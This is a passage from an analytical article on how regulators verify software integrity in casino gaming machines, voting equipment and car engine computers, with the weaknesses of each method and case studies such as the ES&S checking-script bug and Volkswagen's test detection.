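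The obvious weakness is that an altered machine might return the expected values. Toms raises this objection and answers that the hashing function is part of the software that an independent laboratory tested and the regulator verified before installation. That answer assumes the machine still contains the software that passed those tests, which is what the inspector is trying to find out. Toms gives a better answer by suggesting that regulators keep the option of external checks, and calls GAT "a complement to, not a replacement for, traditional verification". GAT does not count as third-party verification, so regulators whose rules require such verification must change those rules before relying on GAT. Missouri requires machines to support both GAT and approved third-party tools.

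### Random seeds and the Kansas rule

If the correct hash of a program never changes, an altered machine doesn't have to compute anything. It can store the right number and return it at every inspection. To prevent this, a central computer can send the machine a random number, called a seed, which changes the correct answer. Gentles and colleagues describe the exchange:

1. The server generates a random seed, combines it with its own copy of the certified program and hashes the result.
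2. It sends the seed, but not the hash, to the gaming machine.
3. The machine combines the seed with its installed program, hashes the result and sends back the hash.
4. The server compares the two hashes. If they differ, it can begin taking the machine out of service.

The Kansas Racing and Gaming Commission's regulation *Central computer system; software validation* (2009) requires the central system to start a signature check whenever a machine is enrolled on it. If the check fails, the machine cannot go into play until someone intervenes at the central system, but the rule does not specify what that person must confirm first.

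Kansas allows the central system to obtain the correct signature in two ways. It can store complete images of the game software, pick a new seed for every check, and calculate the signature itself. Or it can store a table of signatures that another program has calculated in advance. The table must have at least five entries for each game, made with randomly selected seeds, and new entries must replace them every day.

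Here is such a table for one game on two successive days, with invented and shortened values:

| Monday's seed | Correct answer | Tuesday's seed | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40718 | 9e4c | 15526 | b07d |
| 83105 | 21fa | 60942 | 4c19 |
| 27764 | d853 | 33871 | e6a2 |
| 59230 | 70be | 92408 | 085f |
| 11697 | c3d6 | 74053 | a91e |

On Monday a technician enrols a machine. The central system sends it the seed 40718, receives the correct answer, 9e4c, and enables the machine for play. That night a cheat installs an altered game that always returns 9e4c. On Tuesday the technician enrols the machine again, and the central system sends the seed 15526. The altered game returns 9e4c, but the correct answer for the new seed is b07d, so the machine fails the check.

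If the cheat had acted on Monday afternoon and the system picked seeds at random from the table, the old answer would have had a one-in-five chance of passing a second check that day. A longer table would reduce that chance, and a system with full images can eliminate it by never reusing a seed. But full images put copies of every game on the central system, where a thief might find them. Kansas requires password protection and encryption for both the images and the tables.

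Somebody must still have a reference copy of the certified program to calculate each day's answers for the table. For this reason, the Kansas lottery and the commission's electronic security staff must both approve the program that generates the table. If a game consists of several programs, the central system combines their images using a scheme the manufacturer supplies, so the regulator relies on the manufacturer for part of the calculation.

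A fresh seed still does not protect against a machine that keeps a copy of the certified game. Given the seed 15526, for example, the altered game hashes the certified copy on the drive and returns the expected signature, b07d. This works for every seed, however long or unpredictable, although removing the drive would reveal the second program.

The seed's position in the calculation also matters. Gentles and colleagues append it to the end of the program. A function such as SHA-1 works through a file in blocks of 64 bytes and carries only a 20-byte intermediate result from each block to the next. A cheat could therefore run the certified program through the function once, keep the last intermediate result, the few bytes left over and the length of the file, and delete the program. When a seed arrives, the machine can continue from that point and get the right answer. This takes less than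 a hundred bytes of storage, so the cheat doesn't need room for a clean copy.

If the seed comes before the program, it changes the hash calculation from the first block onwards, so the machine needs the entire certified program to produce the correct result. Missouri requires SHA-1 with HMAC, a standard method of combining a hash function with a key, and HMAC feeds in the key before the file. Using a fresh key for each check also protects against a manufacturer that has prepared two programs with the same SHA-1 hash, because their hashes will almost certainly differ once unpredictable data comes before both.

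Both benefits require a key or seed that changes. Toms says that jurisdictions requiring a non-standard seed in their signatures are rare, which suggests that most GAT checks have one fixed correct answer for each program. A cheater could learn that answer by running a GAT check on an unmodified machine.

### Checking downloaded games in Ontario

A casino that delivers games over a network can change the software in hundreds of machines without anyone opening a cabinet. In response, the Alcohol and Gaming Commission of Ontario (AGCO) requires repeated automatic checks, as well as controls on the download itself.

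The AGCO's *Casino Electronic Gaming Devices and Gaming Systems Minimum Technical Standards* (2019) apply to all casino machines, including those that download games. A machine must check its critical software at start-up, before running it, and become unplayable if it finds a fault. It must also support a check on demand, through GAT or another approved method. The system that monitors the casino's machines must also be able to check their software remotely. The AGCO requires protection for the software after it has loaded into memory and while it runs, but does not prescribe the method.

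The AGCO's *Server-Assisted and Server-Based Gaming Minimum Technical Standards* also prohibit downloads from bypassing the machine's own check. A new game can start only after the machine has been idle for at least four minutes, with no credits on it and no errors, and nobody can play during the change. The server records what software changed, when, and who changed it, and keeps the entry for at least 90 days. If an inspector finds an unexpected hash, this log may show whether it came from a recorded update, and an unlogged change would be much more suspicious.

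Ontario also sets a schedule for checking the software used in electronic charitable gaming. The AGCO's *Verification of Critical Game Software*, part of its standard for those systems, requires the central system to check its stored game software immediately before start-up, automatically at regular intervals, and whenever the operator or the AGCO asks. Software that fails a start-up or regular check must stop safely and notify the operator. The results go into an unalterable report that the AGCO can read. The central system must also check each player terminal when it connects and disable the terminal after a set number of failures.

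Repeated checks leave less time for a substituted program to run undetected, although the standard sets no maximum interval between them. They also make it harder for an operator to restore the certified version just before an inspection. However, a program that can answer every check correctly will pass whether or not the operator knows the schedule.

The checksum can be a weak point too. For remote checks of casino machines, Ontario accepts either cryptographic hashes or a cyclic redundancy check (CRC), a short value intended to catch errors in transmission or storage. *System Verification* (2017), a set of training slides from the NIGC, the US federal regulator of tribal gaming, lists 16-bit and 32-bit CRCs alongside SHA-256. A CRC will catch most damaged files, but a cheat can add a few carefully chosen bytes to an altered program so that its CRC matches the original.

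Starting the CRC calculation from a random seed does not fix this, because the seed's effect on the CRC depends on the program's length and not on its contents. If two programs of the same length have the same CRC for one seed, they have the same CRC for every seed.

In a networked casino, the server is the most valuable target. If it both distributes and checks the games, whoever controls it can send out an altered game and approve it everywhere. Ontario therefore requires that an independent device or software be able to check the server's programs. GLI (2024) has a similar requirement in its standard for casino monitoring systems, which many regulators can choose to adopt. The system must be able to check itself, but it must also allow a third-party check that runs independently of any process or security software inside the system.

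### The inspector who corrupted the inspections

All of these methods depend on inspection equipment that hasn't been tampered with. In the early 1990s, agents of Nevada's Gaming Control Board connected laptops to slot machines to check that the machines were working correctly. Ron Harris, a technician in the board's electronics division, secretly wrote a program for the laptops. When agents ran the check, they unknowingly altered the machine so that people who knew about the change could later win a jackpot.

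Prosecutors traced at least $42,000 in illegal jackpots but said nobody knew the real total, according to the Las Vegas Sun's *Slot cheater receives seven year prison term*. They calculated the $42,000 figure from the federal tax forms of Harris and three companions, not from inspection records. A judge sentenced Harris to seven years in prison in 1998.

Harris and a companion came under suspicion after winning $100,000 at keno in Atlantic City. The newspaper does not credit a software check with exposing the scheme. By then Harris had also written a program that predicted the results of certain games, so he no longer needed to tamper with the machines. A signature check could not have detected this second method, because it could work on machines running exactly the certified software. The flaw was in the approved game, whose results were supposed to be unpredictable.

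The laptop scheme, by contrast, did involve altered machines, and an inspector whose reader had not been tampered with could have looked for the change. The checking tool therefore needs its own reference hash, held by someone who doesn't maintain the tool. It also helps if the tool can only read from the machine. A reader for removed storage media can block all writing, whereas a laptop connected to a running machine has to send it commands, and a badly designed port could accept more than a request for a hash. Kansas requires two bodies to approve the program that generates its answers, which is a similar but modest safeguard because one corrupt employee could not authorise a replacement alone.

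### What public audits reveal about floor checks

There appears to be no public figure for how often floor checks find the wrong software. State auditors examine gaming regulators, but their published findings mostly concern money and administration.

Arizona gives the most detail about how many machines its regulator examines. The state's gaming department must certify new, reinstalled or modified machines before casinos use them, and it certified 6,454 in the 2024 fiscal year, according to the Arizona Auditor General's *Performance Audit and Sunset Review* (2025). The department also reviews each of the state's 26 tribal casinos every two years, and it reviewed 11 in 2024.

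The reviews used to be annual. They covered technical standards for gaming devices, among other subjects, according to an earlier audit, the Arizona Auditor General's *Performance Audit and Sunset Review* (2018). The auditors watched one review and read the reports of 11 others. They found that the department had followed its procedures and that the casinos had resolved, or were resolving, all violations. In describing the reviews, the auditors do not say whether any violation involved software.

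An inspector can certify a machine without handling it. When the pandemic kept staff out of casinos, the Arizona Department of Gaming certified new machines by video call (*ADG Annual Report*, 2020). Someone at the casino had to carry out any physical steps, and the inspector saw only what the camera showed.

Audits elsewhere contain even less about floor checks. The Nevada Legislative Auditor's *Audit Report Gaming Control Board* (2011) mentions that the board's technology division inspects gaming devices, but the audit covered the board's financial audits of casinos, tax collection and office controls. The Massachusetts Office of the State Auditor's *Audit of the Massachusetts Gaming Commission Objectives, Scope, and Methodology* describes a later audit that covered subjects such as employee settlements and sports wagering. In Canada, the Auditor General of Ontario's *2012 Annual Report*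 (2012) notes that an audit two years earlier had called for more openness about how much slot machines pay out.

Without such figures, outsiders cannot tell whether substitution is rare or whether inspectors seldom detect it. If five of a casino's 2,000 machines run altered software, an inspector who tests 100 machines at random has only a 23% chance of including at least one of the five. Testing 400 raises the chance to 67%, and GAT makes that much easier than opening each machine. But if the altered software can return the right hash, the inspector may test all five and still find nothing.

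## Hash verification of voting equipment

Election officials publish more about their software checks than casino regulators do. Texas posts its examiners' reports on voting systems, and the EAC posts reports of its visits to counties. These reports show in unusual detail how field checks work and go wrong.

A county's voting system typically has three kinds of equipment. Scanners read and count paper ballots at polling places or in a central office. Ballot-marking devices let voters make their choices on a touchscreen, and the devices then print a paper record. Election management computers prepare the ballots and add up the results. Each kind runs different software, so each needs its own reference hashes.

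### From the laboratory to the county

The laboratory that makes the trusted build also generates the reference hashes and gives them to the EAC. The Texas Secretary of State's *Mastering Hash Validation* (2026), a training course for county officials, describes how the hashes then reach counties. The state obtains the hashes from the EAC and keeps a copy. A county emails the state the name of its vendor and its software version. The state sends back an encrypted file of hashes, with the passcode in a separate message. The county then compares these hashes with those from its own equipment. The vendor never handles the reference hashes, so it could not replace them with matching ones if it had delivered the wrong software.

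Texas counties must check hashes when equipment arrives and again before each election. The pre-election check covers a sample of each type of device, ten devices or 5% of them, whichever is fewer. Ingram (2022), in *Hash Validation Procedures for Logic and Accuracy Testing*, told officials to check at least one device of every type and not to use a comparison tool from the vendor. They can compare the values by eye or with a spreadsheet formula. The training material mistakenly tells officials to expect 32 characters in every SHA-256 hash, though the example beside that advice correctly has 64.

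If the hashes differ, the course tells officials to check that they used the right reference file and followed the steps correctly, and then to contact the vendor or the state. These instructions do not include taking the device out of service.

### The ES&S checking tool

In August 2020 Brian Mechler, an engineer who examines voting systems for Texas, tested the EVS 6.1.1.0 system from Election Systems & Software (ES&S), the largest maker of voting machines in the United States. To check a scanner, an official copied its software onto one USB drive and put the reference hashes and ES&S's checking scripts on another. The official then booted a separate computer from a Linux disc and ran the scripts on it.

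When Mechler forgot to put the reference hashes on the second drive, the script still reported a match for the scanner's software (Mechler, 2020, *Voting System Examination of Election Systems & Software EVS 6.1.1.0*).

The script used a common program called `diff`, which prints the differences between two files. This simplified version has the same fault:

```
differences=$(diff reference.txt measured.txt)
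if [ -z "$differences" ]; then echo "Match"; fi
```

The first line stores any differences that `diff` prints, and the second announces a match if there are none. When the reference file is missing, `diff` sends an error message to a separate output channel, which the script ignores. The list of differences stays empty, so the script announces a match. `diff` also returns a number: 0 if the files are the same, 1 if they differ and 2 if something went wrong. A script that accepted only 0 would have caught the mistake.

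The error message appeared on Mechler's screen just above the success message, but an official could easily overlook it. The scripts for ES&S's other scanners and voting devices had the same bug.

Mechler found another fault in the procedure for election management computers. ES&S instructed users to create "golden" hashes immediately after installing the software and to use those in later checks. This procedure could detect changes made after installation, but if a technician had installed an uncertified version, its hashes would become the reference and the checks would succeed. Appel and Greenhalgh, in *Voting Machine Hashcode Testing*, describe this as a fault of ES&S's checker in general, but Mechler reported it only for the management computers.

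Mechler and ES&S also disagreed about who ran the checks. Mechler wrote that ES&S staff had performed them in place of customers, which was "at best, a conflict of interest". ES&S denied this. In *Voting's Hash Problem*, the journalist Kim Zetter reports that the company told her its technicians performed a different comparison after an upgrade and then encouraged counties to check the hashes themselves. That is hard to reconcile with emails obtained by the news site WhoWhatWhy. Its article *Election Assistance Commission Investigated ES&S Voting Systems* reports that an ES&S representative had told a state lawyer that the company's technicians did run the hash checks. At least one Texas county also had a contract that voided its warranties if it declined ES&S's acceptance testing, which in Texas includes a hash check.

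Douglas Jones, a former chair of Iowa's board of voting-machine examiners, wrote in a comment on Appel and Greenhalgh's article that most counties lack the expertise for acceptance testing. He had suggested that small counties share an election office with qualified staff, as they already share depots for trucks and snowploughs, but nobody took up the idea.

Mechler still recommended certifying the system, provided counties ran the checks themselves with two people present. Texas certified it in January 2021. The bug had already passed through federal certification. In 2008, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, had advised the Election Assistance Commission (EAC) to set up tests for vendors' checking tools. Zetter reports that the EAC still had no plans for such tests four years later. A tester could have done a basic test in minutes by running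 the tool once with a wrong reference and once with none, and checking whether it failed both times.

### A mismatch that counted as a match

The federal response in 2020 concerned a different problem, which Texas found while examining another ES&S version. The software on the ExpressVote, a ballot-marking device, did not match its reference hash. ES&S explained that its technicians sometimes updated these devices from a USB drive, which replaced the main software but left behind an old image file that showed a copyright date at startup. ES&S considered the result a match because it had expected this difference.

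The image was probably harmless, but the policy of ignoring its failed hash check created a security risk. Once officials expect one file to fail, an insider can replace it with a malicious one, and officials will see the same failure as before. In an email quoted by WhoWhatWhy, Mechler compared this to a bank robber knowing which security camera is broken.

The EAC's letters, collected in *ExpressVote 1.0 Trusted Build* (2020), show that on 29 September, weeks before the presidential election, it told ES&S that nobody had tested or certified the USB installation method. An ES&S representative had claimed that the laboratories had approved the method, but both denied it. The EAC threatened to begin decertifying the system. Texas demanded a clean installation on all 720 affected devices in 18 counties.

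Two days later the EAC proposed a milder solution for the whole country. The EAC would treat the old image as a minor change to the certified system, through a procedure called an engineering change order, once the laboratories confirmed that nothing else differed. According to WhoWhatWhy, the inquiry grew to include up to 18 other states, and the EAC approved the change in October.

One laboratory also recommended that officials compare the image file with a list of hashes for the known old images, and reinstall the software if the file matched none of them. This is a sensible way to deal with the mismatch, because a malicious replacement would still fail the check. WhoWhatWhy found no sign that the EAC had told states they must follow this advice.

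In the ExpressVote case, a hash check revealed that a vendor had used an uncertified installation method on hundreds of machines, which apparently no other check had caught. This is evidence against Appel and Greenhalgh's conclusion, based on the faults in the ES&S tool, that hash checks are "even more useless" than they had thought.

### Repairs and remaining faults

ES&S fixed the main faults in a later version. Mechler (2022), in *Voting System Examination of Election Systems & Software EVS 6.2.0.0*, found that the scripts now warned users about missing files and that the management computers' hashes were compared with the laboratory's. But each management computer now ran its own check, and Mechler asked for an independent method.

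Judging by the Texas course, ES&S may have made this change to simplify the check. For version 6.1.1.0, officials start the management computer from a separate Linux disc, so the check doesn't rely on the computer's installed software. For version 6.3.0.0, they use the computer's own operating system, which takes far fewer steps. This procedure is easier to carry out correctly but gives weaker evidence against fraud. The course still teaches both, so some counties probably still use the version in which Mechler found the bug.

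In 2024 Texas examined the procedure again for version 6.3.0.0. The examiners' reports, published with *ECO 1167 related to ES&S Voting System "ESS 6.3.0.0"* (Hurley, 2024), show that some ES&S documents still described comparing two sets of hashes from the same computer. Texas does not allow this, and ES&S revised its documents. The company also listed five files that officials should expect to differ from the reference. One is an installation log, which can never match the laboratory's copy because it contains the date and time of installation. Such exceptions may be unavoidable, but officials have to check those files some other way.

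One Texas examiner pointed out that the checking script was plain text, so a dishonest insider could edit it to report no discrepancies, and suggested compiling the script to make editing harder. Watson, another Texas examiner, had given the same warning about an earlier version. A reference hash for the script, held by the state, would be a more reliable protection, as with casino inspectors' tools.

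### Appel's argument against self-report

Even a perfect script might not detect a deliberate substitution. Andrew Appel, a computer scientist at Princeton University, and Susan Greenhalgh, an election-security adviser at the campaign group Free Speech For People, argue as follows:

1. Anyone who can replace the vote-counting program on a machine may also be able to replace the program that reports its hash.
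2. The replacement can report the reference hash whatever software is installed. The attacker needs only to know the right value, which anyone with a copy of the certified version can calculate.
3. A machine running altered software can therefore give the same report as an honest one.
4. A correct hash reported by the machine is therefore no evidence against a capable attacker.

The argument is sound for machines that report their own hashes. The second premise is hard to deny. The first is true of most ordinary computers, where both programs sit in the same storage, but it can be false if the reporting program is in hardware that the attacker cannot change. The conclusion also allows that a hash check can catch honest mistakes.

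Some checks of voting machines rely on the machine's own report. In the procedure Texas teaches for Hart InterCivic machines, an official plugs in a USB drive, starts the device and selects "Validate" from a menu. The device then calculates its own hashes and stores them on the drive. The official compares them with the expected values elsewhere, but altered software could have written those expected values to the drive.

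In ES&S's procedure for scanners and ballot-marking devices, a separate laptop calculates the hash from a copy of the software, so an altered scanner can't simply report the correct hash. But if the scanner's own software copies the files to the USB drive, an altered version can export a clean copy of the certified program, just as an altered gaming machine can hash a clean copy.

The US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD) records this weakness in the ImageCast X, made by ES&S's competitor Dominion. According to the NVD's *CVE-2022-1740 Detail*, the device's hash display and software export both relied on "self-attestation mechanisms", so an attacker could disguise a malicious application. ES&S's devices may have the same limitation, because officials initialise the device and load an election onto it as part of the procedure, which suggests that it is running its own software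 when they copy the files.

Extracting the software avoids the problem Appel describes only if something other than the suspect software reads the storage. Officials could remove the storage medium, as casino inspectors do, or start the device from a trusted disc. Federal guidelines already call for a way to do the check without using software installed on the voting system. Appel and Greenhalgh add that modern computers have many layers of software beneath the one that officials examine. A copy of the main storage may miss a program hidden in another chip.

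### The federal review of Cochise County

The EAC began offering field reviews to check whether equipment in use matches what it certified. It visited Cochise County, Arizona, on 29 and 30 September 2025 and published the *Cochise County Elections Department, AZ Hash Verification Project Report* (2026) the following June. The review covered the county's management computer, all 23 polling-place scanners, all four central scanners and seven randomly selected ballot-marking devices, and every hash matched.

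The EAC wrote that it could "independently confirm" that the software was equivalent to the certified version. This overstates how independent the checks were, because county staff ran them using ES&S's procedure, after training from ES&S, while an ES&S employee stood by to help. The employee did not touch the equipment, and EAC staff watched throughout. The result is good evidence that the county had no installation errors or unapproved updates, but weaker evidence against altered software that could export a clean copy of the certified program.

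Two of the central scanners were new purchases for an upgrade to version 6.5.0.0, but the review's conclusion concerns version 6.3.0.0. The report does not record which version's reference hashes the county used for those two scanners.

The terms of the review also limit what anyone can infer from it. Under the *Agreement to Participate in U.S. Election Assistance Commission Field Services Program* (Freitag, 2025), counties take part voluntarily, can withdraw at any time, and do not have to follow the EAC's advice. EAC staff may not perform the tests. A county can correct any problem before the EAC releases the data, although the final report should list both the problem and the correction.

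The EAC has published similar reviews elsewhere. *Benton County, Washington Hash Verification Project* (2026) reports that the hashes of two servers matched. Reviews in Hawaii (Election Assistance Commission, 2025) and Pennsylvania (*Delaware County, Pennsylvania Hash Verification Project*, 2025) involved Hart equipment. If officials there used the method that Texas teaches, their results relied on self-report. Counties that volunteer are likely to be the careful ones, so these reviews cannot show how common substitution is nationwide.

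### How many devices to check

Cochise checked all its scanners but only seven ballot-marking devices. If somebody had altered a tenth of the devices in a large fleet, a random sample of seven would include at least one altered device 52% of the time, since the chance that all seven were unaltered would be 0.9<sup>7</sup>, or 48%.

In general, if a share *p* of the devices is altered, the chance that *n* random checks will find at least one is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. To reach 95% when a tenth are altered, officials need 29 checks:

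| Share of devices altered | 3 checks | 7 checks | 10 checks | Checks needed for 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 88% | 99% | 99.9% | 5 |
| 10% | 27% | 52% | 65% | 29 |
| 1% | 3% | 7% | 10% | 299 |

If a given share of devices has been altered, the size of the fleet hardly affects the chance of finding one unless the sample includes a large part of the fleet. The Texas rule, which requires checking 5% of devices or ten, whichever is fewer, is therefore poorly suited to finding fraud. A county with 2,000 ballot-marking devices has to check only ten, and a county with 60 has to check three. If six of those 60 were altered, checking three would find at least one only 28% of the time.

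Small samples work much better against vendor errors. If ES&S had sent the wrong update to every device in a county, a single check would reveal it. An attacker who wants to change a close local race may need only a few machines, and nearly all samples of this size would miss them. The calculations also assume that officials choose the devices at random and that the check always recognises altered software. If a tenth of the fleet were altered and altered devices passed the check half the time, seven checks would detect an altered device only 30% of the time.

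### VotingWorks' signed hash

VotingWorks, a nonprofit that publishes its code, uses a security chip to make a voting machine's report about itself harder to fake. Most American voting machines come from three companies that keep their technology secret. Levine (2025), in *Can publicly viewable software code help restore faith in voting machines?*, reported that VotingWorks was the first company to seek federal certification for a system based on public code.

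In the check described in VotingWorks' *Signed Hash Validation*, a voting machine assembles a short message containing the hash of its system, the software version, an election identifier and the current time. A security chip inside the machine signs the message with a private key. The machine then displays the message, the signature and a certificate for its public key as a QR code, which an official or observer can scan with a phone.

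The phone opens a VotingWorks website, which first checks that VotingWorks issued the certificate. It then uses the machine's public key from the certificate to check the signature. If both checks succeed, the website shows the message's contents so the user can compare them with what the machine displays.

The chip is designed to use the private key only if the system hash is correct. Altered software can display any hash on the screen, but it should not be able to get the chip to sign the message. This contradicts the first premise of Appel's argument, because replacing the machine's software does not give the attacker control of the chip.

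The website does not send the machine a fresh random number, so an altered machine might display a code that somebody recorded earlier. The timestamp should expose an old code if the user compares it with a separate clock. But someone with access to an unaltered machine might be able to set its clock forward, record codes for election day and then install altered software.

VotingWorks makes the machine, issues the certificate and runs the website. A successful check therefore shows that the software is genuine VotingWorks software, but the EAC may not have certified that version. Officials can find out whether it did by comparing the hash in the code with the laboratory's reference.

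### Checking the count on paper

Election officials can also test how the machines behave. On election day in November 2026, Georgia collected voting machines from three randomly chosen counties. State staff entered the same votes they had entered on the state's own equipment a week earlier and confirmed that the results matched, according to WSB-TV's *Georgia Election 2026* (2026). This tests whether the machines behave as expected but doesn't establish that they run the certified software. A program that altered votes only after several hundred people had voted could pass.

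Appel and Greenhalgh prefer to check the election itself. Voters mark paper ballots by hand, scanners count them, and officials then inspect a random sample of the ballots. In a risk-limiting audit, officials keep sampling until they have strong evidence that the reported winner won. If the evidence never becomes strong enough, they count every ballot by hand.

Suppose the scanners report that Ana beat Ben by 60% to 40%. In one common method, the auditors start with the number 1 and draw ballots at random. They multiply the number by 1.2 for each vote for Ana and by 0.8 for each vote for Ben, and stop if it reaches 20. If the first 150 ballots include 90 for Ana and 60 for Ben, the number is about 20.5 and the audit ends. If Ben had really won or tied, the number would have at most a one-in-twenty chance of ever reaching 20, whatever software the scanners were running.

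The audit doesn't show whether the scanners ran the certified version. Hurley, one of the Texas examiners, argues that hash validation matters because only it lets the public feel confident that they did. Appel and Greenhalgh care more about whether the right candidate won, and the paper ballots are much better evidence of that. Texas requires a hash check before each election, which can expose a bad installation while there is still time to replace it, and a partial hand count afterwards, which can expose errors that the hash check missed.

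An audit is reliable only if officials keep the paper ballots secure and the ballots show what voters chose. An altered ballot-marking device could print the wrong candidate's name, and if the voter did not notice, even a complete hand count would repeat the error. This is why Appel and Greenhalgh want voters to mark their ballots by hand.

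## Engine software: altered programs and approved programs that cheat

A modern car's engine computer reads sensors for temperature, air pressure and speed, and controls the fuel injection and much of the exhaust cleaning, so its program has a large effect on how much the car pollutes. Owners sometimes replace the approved program with one that gives more power. Manufacturers can also build cheating into the program they submit for approval. Checking whether a car runs the approved program may reveal an owner's replacement, but it will not detect cheating that was already in the program when it was approved.

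### California's software check

California requires most older cars to pass an emissions inspection, the Smog Check, every two years. Since 19 July 2021, a car can also fail if its engine computer contains a modified program that the state has not approved. Such programs were already illegal, but inspectors had found them difficult or impossible to detect, according to the Bureau of Automotive Repair's *Illegal Software Modifications Detected During Smog Check Inspections*. The bureau runs the inspections, while a separate agency, the California Air Resources Board, certifies new vehicles and approves aftermarket software.

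The inspector connects the state's equipment to the car's diagnostic socket and reads two values, which the Bureau of Automotive Repair's *Cal ID and CVN Detect Programming Modifications* explains. The calibration identification (Cal ID) is the manufacturer's name for the program. The calibration verification number (CVN) is a checksum that the engine computer calculates from the program's contents. If somebody alters the program without changing its Cal ID, the CVN should still change.

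Hedglin (2021), in *BAR-OIS Modified Software Implementation*, told the bureau's advisory group that the bureau would compare the two values with those of similar vehicles and approved aftermarket software.

This check tests only whether the software matches an approved version. Stumpf (2021) pointed out in *California Starts Cracking Down on Non-Approved ECU Tunes Today. Here's Why* that a car that had always passed could now fail because its software did not match, even if it polluted no more than before. Some owners called this arbitrary, but the Smog Check does not routinely measure the exhaust of cars from model year 2000 onwards, which make up about 97% of those on the road, according to the Bureau of Automotive Repair's *Smog Check Performance Report* (2026). The inspector looks over the emissions parts and otherwise relies on what the car's computer reports. If somebody has altered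 that computer's program, the rest of its report is less trustworthy.

### Building a reference set from cars in use

A casino regulator starts with a hash from the laboratory, whereas California built much of its reference set from the cars themselves. The bureau began collecting Cal IDs, CVNs and vehicle identification numbers during inspections in 2015, and these data became the basis for deciding which cars fail, according to SEMA News, published by the trade association for makers of aftermarket car parts. Hedglin does not say whether the bureau also uses official lists from manufacturers.

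The method relies on the fact that most owners never touch their engine software. Suppose the state has inspected 10,000 cars of the same model, year and engine, and has found these invented values:

| Cal ID | CVN | Cars | Where the program came from |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 5C1E08B2 | 6,140 | The factory |
| A101 | 91D7F3A0 | 3,810 | An update from the manufacturer |
| A100 | E20B4476 | 38 | A popular tuning company |
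| A102 | 40AC19D5 | 9 | The manufacturer's newest update |
| A100 | Three different values | 3 | Owners who altered their own cars |

The state sees only the first three columns. The two large groups are almost certainly genuine, and the three cars with unique CVNs look suspicious. The groups of 38 and nine are harder to classify. If the state accepts every program found in at least 30 cars, it will pass the tuning company's program and fail nine owners whose dealers installed the latest update. Raising the minimum to 50 catches the tuned cars, but the nine owners still fail. No minimum classifies both groups correctly, because more cars have the illegal program than the latest update.

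The tuned program keeps the factory Cal ID, A100, but has a different CVN, while the manufacturer's update has a new Cal ID. A rule that each Cal ID may have only one CVN would therefore sort all five rows correctly. The rule would fail if the tuning company gave its program a new Cal ID.

Somebody therefore has to identify the uncommon programs. Peter Treydte, SEMA's director of emissions compliance, said the bureau had already linked particular identifiers to kinds of modification, including approved ones. In Ford Muscle's *According to BAR You Can Still Tune a Vehicle in California*, Treydte expected the first failures to be for blatant tuning that probably increased emissions. Bureau staff were also confident that a recalibration for larger wheels or tyres would not fail a car, according to the SEMA Action Network's *California Smog Inspectors to Check for Illegally Tuned Vehicles*. This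 is a sensible way to start with an imperfect reference set, but some unapproved software will pass.

A more basic flaw of a fleet-derived reference is that it records what most cars run, which may differ from what the regulator certified. If a manufacturer installed an uncertified program across a model, those cars would match the reference, and any car still running the certified version would be flagged as altered. Only a reference from the certification process can expose this.

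California's check of heavy trucks flags a truck whose diagnostic system appears not to match "a certified configuration created by the engine manufacturer", according to the California Air Resources Board's *Referee Referral*. The owner must have the certified configuration restored, which may mean installing the manufacturer's latest certified software, and then take the truck to a state inspection centre called a Referee.

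### Failures and appeals

The Bureau of Automotive Repair expected only five to ten cars a day to fail under the new rule. According to its *Smog Check Executive Summary Report* for 2020, stations had carried out 10,277,507 initial inspections the previous year, or about 28,000 a day. The forecast was therefore one failure in every 2,800 to 5,600 cars. SEMA's Action Network said, for comparison, that roughly 10,000 cars a month failed for other reasons, but the bureau's failure total for 2020 averages about 86,000 a month.

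There appears to be no public count of how many cars have failed the software check. The Bureau of Automotive Repair's *Smog Check Executive Summary Report* for 2025 lists 10,462,139 initial inspections on the equipment that runs the check, and 814,161 failures. It divides the failures into broad groups such as visual and functional, with no separate line for modified software.

Even an accurate count of failures would not show how many cars have altered software. The bureau targeted blatant cases, and petrol cars up to eight years old are exempt from the two-yearly inspection, though not from inspection when they change hands. An owner can also reinstall the factory program shortly before an inspection. Vermeulen, Kontses and colleagues (2023) report in *Tampering of environmental protection systems on vehicles* that roadside inspections in Europe suggest up to 10% of trucks have had their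 emissions systems tampered with. They had no comparable figure for passenger cars. The truck estimate includes physical tampering, and truck operators have stronger financial motives than most car owners, so it is a poor guide to Californian cars.

An owner whose car fails can restore the factory program or install an approved one, then return for another inspection. An owner who believes the software was legal all along can have a Referee examine the car, and Hedglin mentions a signed statement from a dealer as evidence. This appeal is needed because checking against the reference set may wrongly flag a rare factory program as illegal. Referees handled 5,475 disputes over inspections and repairs in 2025, not only those about software. Someone who unknowingly bought a modified car can file a complaint with the bureau but still has to get the software changed.

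### Relying on the car's own report

The engine computer calculates its own CVN, so Appel's argument about voting machines applies here too. An altered program may be able to report the number the inspector expects. Tests in Europe show that other information a car reports about itself can be wrong. Vermeulen and colleagues obtained 32 tampering systems and tested them on the bench and in vehicles. Several did not work, but others disabled emissions controls without triggering the driver's warning light.

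A dishonest inspector can defeat the check without altering any software. In "clean plugging", the inspector connects the state's equipment to another car that is known to pass, or to a simulator that generates passing data. The Cal ID and CVN may then be genuine but belong to the wrong car. The bureau looks for suspicious patterns in the inspection data. In 2025 it filed 115 cases against stations and technicians based on this data, and 92 cases ended with a revoked licence. These figures cover all types of inspection fraud.

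State staff also test randomly selected cars at the roadside, with the owners' consent. In 2024 and 2025, 14% of the cars failed this test within a year of their Smog Check. Fraud is one possible reason, but parts also wear out, and the two groups of cars differ somewhat. State employees connect the equipment themselves, which prevents clean plugging, but the test still relies on data from the car's computer.

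### How Volkswagen's software recognised a test

When California began enforcing its rule, an official defended it by pointing to cheating by carmakers. "The best examples of all are the alterations of vehicles such as VW did", the official told Klein (2021), in *California's ECU Tuning Policy*. Volkswagen is an odd example, because its cars would have passed the new check. The cheating was in the software installed at the factory, so the cars' Cal IDs and CVNs would have matched those of every similar car.

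Regulators test a new model on rollers, which let the wheels turn while the car stands still. A driver follows a published speed profile. The main American city test lasts 1,877 seconds and covers 17.77 kilometres. Because the profile is published, anyone can repeat the test and get comparable results, but the manufacturer knows in advance exactly how the car will be driven.

Volkswagen had reasons to want one mode for emissions tests and another for normal driving. Feeding exhaust gas back into a diesel engine greatly reduces its emissions of nitrogen oxides, which are harmful pollutants, but produces more soot, which clogs a filter. According to a complaint by New York's attorney general, the filter would have lasted only 50,000 miles in normal use, and Volkswagen had to make it last 120,000. Cleaning the exhaust fully only during tests would make the filter wear out more slowly.

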